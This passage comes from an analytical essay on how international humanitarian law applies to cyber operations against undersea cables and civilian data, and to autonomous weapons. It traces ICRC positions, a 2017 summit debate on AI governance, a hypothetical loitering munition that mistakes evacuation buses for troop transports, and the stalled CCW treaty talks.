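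Proportionality concerns death, injury and damage to civilian objects, so ordinary inconvenience does not count. If disabling an object is damage, the attacker must weigh the damage to a water company whose pumps stop because they have lost their control signal. Otherwise, it must weigh only the harm to people who fall ill. In the December scenario, the agency has given up its paper lists and local stores, which makes the expected harm larger and should make the attack harder to justify. But the attacker can weigh only harm it could reasonably have foreseen, so the agency would have to tell both sides which links it needs. That information would also help anyone who wanted to stop the aid.

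The duty to take precautions could change the plan even if the expected harm is not excessive. The attackers should check whether they can block the military traffic alone, shorten the outage or choose another target that offers a similar advantage with less danger to civilians. They must give an effective warning if circumstances permit, though a warning may let the army reroute its orders. If they can choose between switching the station off with a cyber operation and blowing it up, the law may require them to switch it off, because engineers could then restore service sooner. The broad definition of attack therefore doesn't rule out cyber operations.

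The country that owns the cable also has duties. The ICRC wants states to separate military from civilian systems where feasible, and Rodenhäuser suggests letting hospitals and impartial aid agencies keep satellite links as a backup. A small country with one cable may have no practical way to separate the traffic, and its army will not want to give up its best connection.

### Whether data are objects

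Suppose the hackers also release a program that spreads from the landing station and wipes files in government offices and hospitals but leaves the computers working. IHL protects civilian "objects", but the treaty does not mention data. Biggio and Kastelic found 11 states that had considered whether data are objects. Two denied that they are, seven gave data some protection as objects, and two wanted further study.

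Israel and Denmark are the two states that deny data can be an object. They define an object as something visible and tangible, a description from the ICRC's own 1987 commentary on the Protocol. They accept that an operation against data can still be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical things. That would cover wiping the dosage records in an intensive care unit, but probably not wiping a land registry.

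The ICRC now argues that excluding essential civilian data would leave a serious gap in protection, because tax records, bank accounts and election lists once kept on paper now exist only on servers. Burning a civilian archive would destroy a civilian object, so it would be odd if soldiers could freely delete the same archive from a server. This comparison is the best argument for the broad view. The weak point in the ICRC's argument is the word "essential", which does not appear in the treaty's rule on civilian objects. Treating all data as objects could make it unlawful to delete any civilian file on purpose, but protecting only essential data would require someone to decide which data qualify.

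The dispute over whether data are objects matters less for hospitals than for the land registry. Zhou reports that states and experts have recognised in discussions that rules protecting particular objects and activities also cover the data they rely on. Medical files and an aid agency's lists can therefore have protection whichever side is right about data in general. If data are objects, the wiper program may also be unlawful as an indiscriminate attack, because it spreads without distinguishing between military and civilian systems. The dispute is mainly about deleting and altering data, so it does little to protect people whose details an intruder only copies, as happened at the ICRC in 2022.

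### The 2024 resolution and the UN talks

Eight years later, states addressed a situation close to the December scenario in a resolution of the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, *Protecting civilians and other protected persons and objects* (October 2024). It calls on warring parties to protect infrastructure essential to the general availability of the internet, including undersea cables and "orbit communication networks". It also covers medical services and relief work that depend on ICTs. GPS, the other example from 2016, is harder to fit under the resolution because it is a navigation system and the US military runs it.

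The resolution would not decide the cable case, because it asks for protection consistent with obligations that states already have, acknowledges their "diversity of views" and calls for further study. It matters because states accepted in one text that the rules of IHL protect civilians against the risks of cyber activity, which some states had contested in UN talks.

In their November 2016 article, Kaspersen and her co-authors thought security might come to depend on decentralised networks such as Anonymous, the hacker collective that had declared war on Islamic State. They complained that such efforts were haphazard and poorly coordinated. In November 2025 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a law institute, published a joint study, *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations* (2025). The first recommendation in the researchers' summary, the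 ICRC's *From hackers to tech companies* (2025), is that states should avoid involving civilians in armed conflict at all, which runs against the 2016 article's idea of relying on such networks.

A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack while doing so. Better coordination would increase this risk for volunteers, because one who takes targets from an army's chat group is closer to direct participation than one acting alone. Company staff who carry out cyber operations for an army run the same risk, which is a strong objection to letting firms fight back. Bank staff who only repair their own network do not. The ICRC's 2026 working paper cites counts of dozens of hacker groups in wars between states since 2022, some of which have struck medical facilities and food production.

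In July 2026 the argument moved to the UN's Global Mechanism, a new permanent forum on the security of ICTs. Noa Schreuer, an ICRC legal adviser, asked states to focus on operations that cause non-physical damage and on protecting digital data. Her speech, the ICRC's *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026), also raised the military use of civilian data centres. She did not say that the law already favoured the ICRC's view on either dispute, and she acknowledged that some questions needed further discussion. That November, the ICRC's *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026) announced broader guidance on respecting IHL. Such guidance can help a commander who wants to comply, but it does not bind a state that interprets "attack" narrowly.

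Schreuer also asked whether existing law provides enough safeguards against increasingly autonomous cyber capabilities, or whether states need additional limits. The November 2016 article had quoted William Hix, an American general who expected machines to make decisions at speeds that would challenge people's ability to cope. A commander can weigh the harm to hospitals that depend on a cable before approving a plan to cut it. If software finds and cuts the cable within seconds, there is no time for that, so someone has to set the software's limits beforehand.

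## Autonomous weapons and the governance of AI

Anyone who sends out a weapon that picks its own targets has to judge the attack before knowing exactly what it will hit. Kaspersen, Eide and Shetler-Jones discussed such weapons in their November 2016 article, but they doubted that weapons would be AI's largest effect on war. They thought the largest effect might come through social media, where algorithms connect like-minded people across borders and close them off from other views until some become radicals. Automation could make this worse in countries that failed to help displaced workers into new jobs, where young people without prospects might follow leaders who blamed a foreign enemy.

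They pointed to Islamic State's recruitment videos and to governments that employed online trolls. These examples show that people were already using social media as a tool of conflict, but they do not show that the algorithms themselves radicalise anyone, which is the part of the argument about AI.

### Easier wars and harder treaties

Kaspersen and her co-authors worried first that if machines did the killing far away, voters might tolerate a war more readily and a government might find it easier to start one. They also warned that the country using the weapons might not be as safe as it seemed, because an enemy who cannot reach the operators has a reason to attack civilians instead. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, argued similarly in Geneva the following June that the growing separation between users and targets lowers the threshold for violence,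 according to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017). This applies equally to drones that a pilot steers from another continent. Autonomy adds to the problem mainly by letting a few operators run many weapons at once.

States were already debating a ban in 2016, and the article gives several reasons why the debate had stalled. One is that experts could not agree whether autonomous weapons would favour the defender, and so perhaps deter an invasion, or favour the attacker, and perhaps encourage one. The disagreement is understandable, since a swarm that can destroy tanks crossing a border can also destroy the tanks defending it. Kaspersen and her co-authors added that a country's position might depend on whether it expected to master the technology or to be its victim.

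Another obstacle was the number of parties an agreement would have to cover. The first nuclear bombs took thousands of scientists and billions of dollars, and 70 years later only states had acquired nuclear weapons. But by 2016, more than 70 countries were operating satellites, companies and universities were launching small ones, and a committed amateur could do genetic engineering in a basement. The article counts drones and AI among these cheap technologies with both civilian and military uses.

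Much of the research had also moved outside government. According to the article, private companies had invested more in AI research in five years than governments had since the field began. In 2015 Uber hired a team of robotics researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, which crippled their work for the US Department of Defense. Kaspersen and her co-authors thought states could accept private research if they could oversee it, but that innovation was moving too fast for states to keep up, and that industry had not made up for this with rules of its own.

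These difficulties don't make a treaty impossible. Private firms also make most of the world's industrial chemicals, and the Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by sending inspectors to their plants. Software is much harder to inspect than a chemical plant. But armies are the main buyers of advanced weapons, and a treaty can stop them from buying autonomous ones, even if some hobbyists still build their own.

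The article's last trend is its most pessimistic. The article argues that history suggests people will eventually turn any technology into a weapon, even one that troubles them. It uses the idea of "securitisation" from the political scientist Ole Wæver, who described how leaders claim necessity to get around legal or moral limits. A minister might say that terrorists can now obtain a technology, so the army must develop it first to defend against it. Governments can also avoid public unease by doing the research in secret.

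The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons is one good counterexample. States adopted it before armies had used the weapons on any scale, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. But that ban was easier to agree on because it covered one narrow kind of device with limited military value, whereas autonomy is a feature that engineers can add to almost any weapon.

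### Law and "soft governance"

Kaspersen and her co-authors wanted regulators to anticipate how a technology might become a weapon, without holding back its peaceful uses. They thought laws and regulations, which they called "hard governance", were still necessary but too slow to do this alone. They proposed adding faster "soft governance": laboratory standards, testing and certification, insurance policies, and committees like those academics use to approve and oversee dangerous research.

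Suppose a company makes a delivery drone that can recognise and follow a vehicle. A certification body could refuse to approve the drone unless the company made it hard to attach explosives. An insurer could charge more if the company sold to unknown buyers, and a review committee could ask whether the tracking software should be published at all. None of them would have to wait for legislation or a treaty.

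Certification and liability insurance, however, do little to restrain an army, which does not sell its drones to consumers or insure itself against lawsuits from the enemy. A secret laboratory can also avoid outside review, as the article's account of secret research implies. Soft governance is therefore weakest in weapons programmes, the article's main concern. It could still help with testing. In April 2016 the ICRC told states that there were no standard methods for testing autonomous weapons, and engineers could develop such methods long before governments agreed on a ban.

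### Kaspersen at the Geneva summit

The AI for Good summit of June 2017 was mostly about poverty, health and education, and the programme had no session on weapons. On the first day, Kaspersen co-moderated the plenary on a roadmap for AI. De Geyter (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported a disagreement there about timing. Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office said that soft law could put standards into practice and might eventually lead to hard law. Cindy Smith, the director of a UN institute for research on crime, said there was no time to wait for a convention. De Geyter does not quote Kaspersen.

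On the second day, in a session led by Yoshua Bengio, Bengio suggested moving the debate about AI and inequality out of politics and into research. According to the captions in ITU's *AI for Prosperity* (2017), Kaspersen replied that data is highly political for every country. States have their own rules on what data may leave their territory, and they measure things differently. She recalled that a change of metrics had left a ten-year gap in a set of statistics, and remarked that Switzerland ranked first in innovation because its inventors file so many patents. Philippe Beaudoin of Element AI objected that some data is hardly political, such as the public collection of labelled photographs that had driven progress in computer vision. He was right about the photographs, but Kaspersen was thinking of countries at war, where even an internet connection can be a military asset.

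She also told the panel that prosperity includes living without violence and armed conflict. Bengio asked whether she meant the military use of AI. She said she spent much of her time worrying about such scenarios, but that her point was broader. This is the closest she came in these sessions to discussing autonomous weapons, and she did not say what should be done about them.

Several speakers wanted a new global agency for AI or its data. Kaspersen, speaking for herself and not the ICRC, said she was not a fan of the idea. She preferred a hub of knowledge that different organisations could draw on. She liked the suggestion that technical experts might spend a couple of years inside an aid organisation, but she did not want a separate profession of "humanitarian data scientists" because she feared they would end up isolated. In her experience of UN reform, the best people on politically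 sensitive matters had been electrical engineers who later moved into policy.

On the last morning she moderated the plenary on poverty. According to ITU's *Plenary 8* (2017), she opened by saying that she saw the digital divide as less a matter of access than of governance, because countries that adopt technology quickly need institutions that can keep up. She then pressed the speakers about protection. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, imagined a poor girl using her face to log in to a private account on a shared phone. Kaspersen asked how the girl would protect herself, and Sandberg admitted that nobody knew yet. When an audience member won applause by calling for a UN treaty on data protection, Kaspersen pointed out that the UN is a collection of member states, all of which would have to agree.

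Her fullest remarks on governance came that afternoon, on the panel about governments and industry. According to ITU's captions, she proposed combining technical standards with agile governance, but said that some hard means of securing compliance would still be necessary. She said the rules would have to be global, because companies do not want to accept limits that their competitors can ignore. She also warned against "pockets of governance", in which one field regulates a technology in a way that complicates its regulation in another. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, put more weight on softer measures. He would try technical solutions first, then soft governance, and turn to hard law only where necessary, for example to punish wrongdoers.

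Much of this repeats the 2016 article, but what she called forensics is new. Other speakers had proposed an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN and a Geneva Convention on digital rights. Kaspersen thought these proposals reflected a wish for an independent international body that could examine algorithms, the use of data and safety checks to find out what a system was really doing. She did not say who would run it, and the idea fits awkwardly with the dislike of a global agency she had expressed the day before. But it is useful for weapons. After an autonomous weapon hit the wrong target, an investigator would need its sensor recordings, its software and the settings its operators chose, and the army that launched it would have strong reasons to keep them secret.

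### The ICRC on human control

The ICRC's paper for the April 2016 CCW meeting, *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross*, deliberately defines autonomous weapons broadly enough to include some already in use. Some defences on ships and bases shoot down incoming rockets by themselves after an operator switches them on. Certain missiles and torpedoes pick a target after launch, and "loitering munitions" circle over a wide area for a long time, looking for something to hit.

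The ICRC found the rocket defences comparatively easy to accept because people can predict what they will do. They perform a single task against a limited kind of target and stay in one place, and a person can turn them off. A weapon is less predictable if it moves more widely, operates for longer, encounters civilians, works in a swarm or learns from its surroundings. A weapon that sets its own goals would be inherently unpredictable.

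The paper distinguishes three stages at which people can exercise control: when they develop the weapon, when they decide to activate it, and while it is operating. Everyone accepts that people have control in the first two stages, but they dispute whether this can make up for having little or none in the third. In 2016 the ICRC said that this depends on the weapon and the circumstances, but that the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions all require some human control over attacks. This fits Lawand's call for limits on autonomy instead of a ban.

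### The buses

The ICRC has illustrated the danger with a sensor that mistakes civilian buses for troop transports. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to patrol a road for two hours and attack any troop transport it finds. The enemy used the road that morning, but in the afternoon the local authorities begin evacuating a town by bus along the same road. The buses are about as long and as warm as army vehicles and travel in a column, so the munition attacks the first one.

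The first failure is one of distinction, since a bus full of evacuees is a civilian object and its passengers are civilians. A better sensor would solve only part of the problem, because armies sometimes move soldiers by bus, and a bus that carries troops to the front can be a lawful target. Even if the sensor correctly recognises a bus, whether the bus may lawfully be attacked depends on who is inside and what it is doing.

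The proportionality assessment then fails without anyone noticing. The commander may have estimated the civilian harm honestly, based on a road with only military traffic, but by the afternoon that estimate is out of date. Because the munition has classified the passengers as soldiers, it does not abort the attack, and its software would count no civilian deaths even if it had been designed to count them.

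Precautions fail because nobody is watching the target. A pilot might notice luggage on a vehicle's roof and break off the attack, but a commander who has launched an autonomous munition never learns that the target is civilian. The error can also recur. A gunner who hits a bus may realise the mistake and stop, but a second munition with the same software will attack the next bus for the same reason.

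According to the ICRC, programmers may not know the situations in which an army will later use their weapon, and a commander may lack the knowledge or intent that a war crime requires. But a commander who knowingly launches a weapon whose effects cannot be predicted may be criminally responsible if that decision was reckless. If tests had shown that the sensor confused buses with army vehicles, sending the weapon over an evacuation route would be hard to defend. The state remains responsible for violations by its forces even if no individual has committed a crime.

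An obvious safeguard is to have somebody watch the munition and stop it if necessary, an arrangement often called a "human on the loop". In 2021, Kaspersen and Kobi Leins, an Australian specialist in law and technology, criticized the phrase as too reassuring in *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"*, an article for the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs. In the bus case, a supervisor who sees only a symbol marked "troop transport" and has a few seconds to react will probably let the attack go ahead. The 2016 article treated autonomy mainly as a matter of strategy and said little about the person at the controls. The later one considers what that person can actually do, which is much closer to the ICRC's concern.

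### From limits to a treaty

By May 2021 the ICRC had decided that existing law was not enough. The *ICRC position on autonomous weapon systems* called for new binding rules prohibiting autonomous weapons that target human beings or whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The rules would also limit the types of target other autonomous weapons may attack, how long, how widely and how often they may do so, and their use where civilians are present. People would have to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time. In October 2023 the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general jointly urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

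These rules would probably have saved the buses. Commanders could not have sent the munition after vehicles full of people on a road that civilians might use, or at least not for two hours without supervision. The rules would still have allowed the rocket defences.

Some states, including Russia and the United States, have held that existing IHL is sufficient, and their case is serious. The rules on attacks apply to every weapon, whatever its technology. If a weapon can't distinguish a bus from a troop transport, using it on a road that carries both is already unlawful, and Article 36 already requires states that have joined the Protocol to review the weapon beforehand. Soldiers make mistakes too, often because they are tired or frightened. In a working paper for the CCW talks in 2018, the United States argued that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties by making attacks more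 accurate. A ban might then rule out a weapon that would have killed fewer people than the alternative.

The ICRC agrees that IHL already applies, but argues that the general rules do not specify how long a commander may let a munition search or how much uncertainty is too much, and that states answer these questions differently. Reviews cannot settle these questions because few states conduct reviews and there is no agreed standard for testing. Accuracy also depends on the setting. A sensor may outperform soldiers in the desert, where it was tested, and do much worse in a town. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to letting a machine decide to kill a person. This objection explains the proposed ban on targeting people better than the legal argument does, but a state that cares only about the number of casualties has no reason to share it.

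### Why the ban stalled

The CCW talks moved slowly. States held informal meetings from 2014 and set up a formal group of experts in December 2016, while Kaspersen was at the ICRC. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, which confirm that IHL applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

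On 21 November 2026, a CCW conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, but states did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

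This record gives little support to the idea that uncertainty about whether autonomous weapons favour attackers or defenders was holding up a ban. States argued in public about definitions, human control and whether they needed new law at all. For the ICRC, the distinction between attack and defence has no legal importance, because IHL treats a defensive attack like any other attack, although the distinction may matter for military or ethical reasons. Governments do not publish their war plans, so the uncertainty may still have influenced them in private. But resolving it would not have produced a ban. If experts had agreed that autonomous weapons favour defenders, more states would have wanted them. If experts had agreed that they favour attackers, the states with the best weapons would have had more to lose by giving them up.

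The article's remark about masters and victims of the technology has proved more accurate, since two of the leading military powers have resisted binding rules. Its point about the spread of cheap technology explains less about the talks, where the resistance came from governments with large arms industries rather than from hackers or small companies. That point may matter more after the expert talks end, because a treaty that both powers accepted would still have to deal with armed groups that can buy a drone and add the software themselves.
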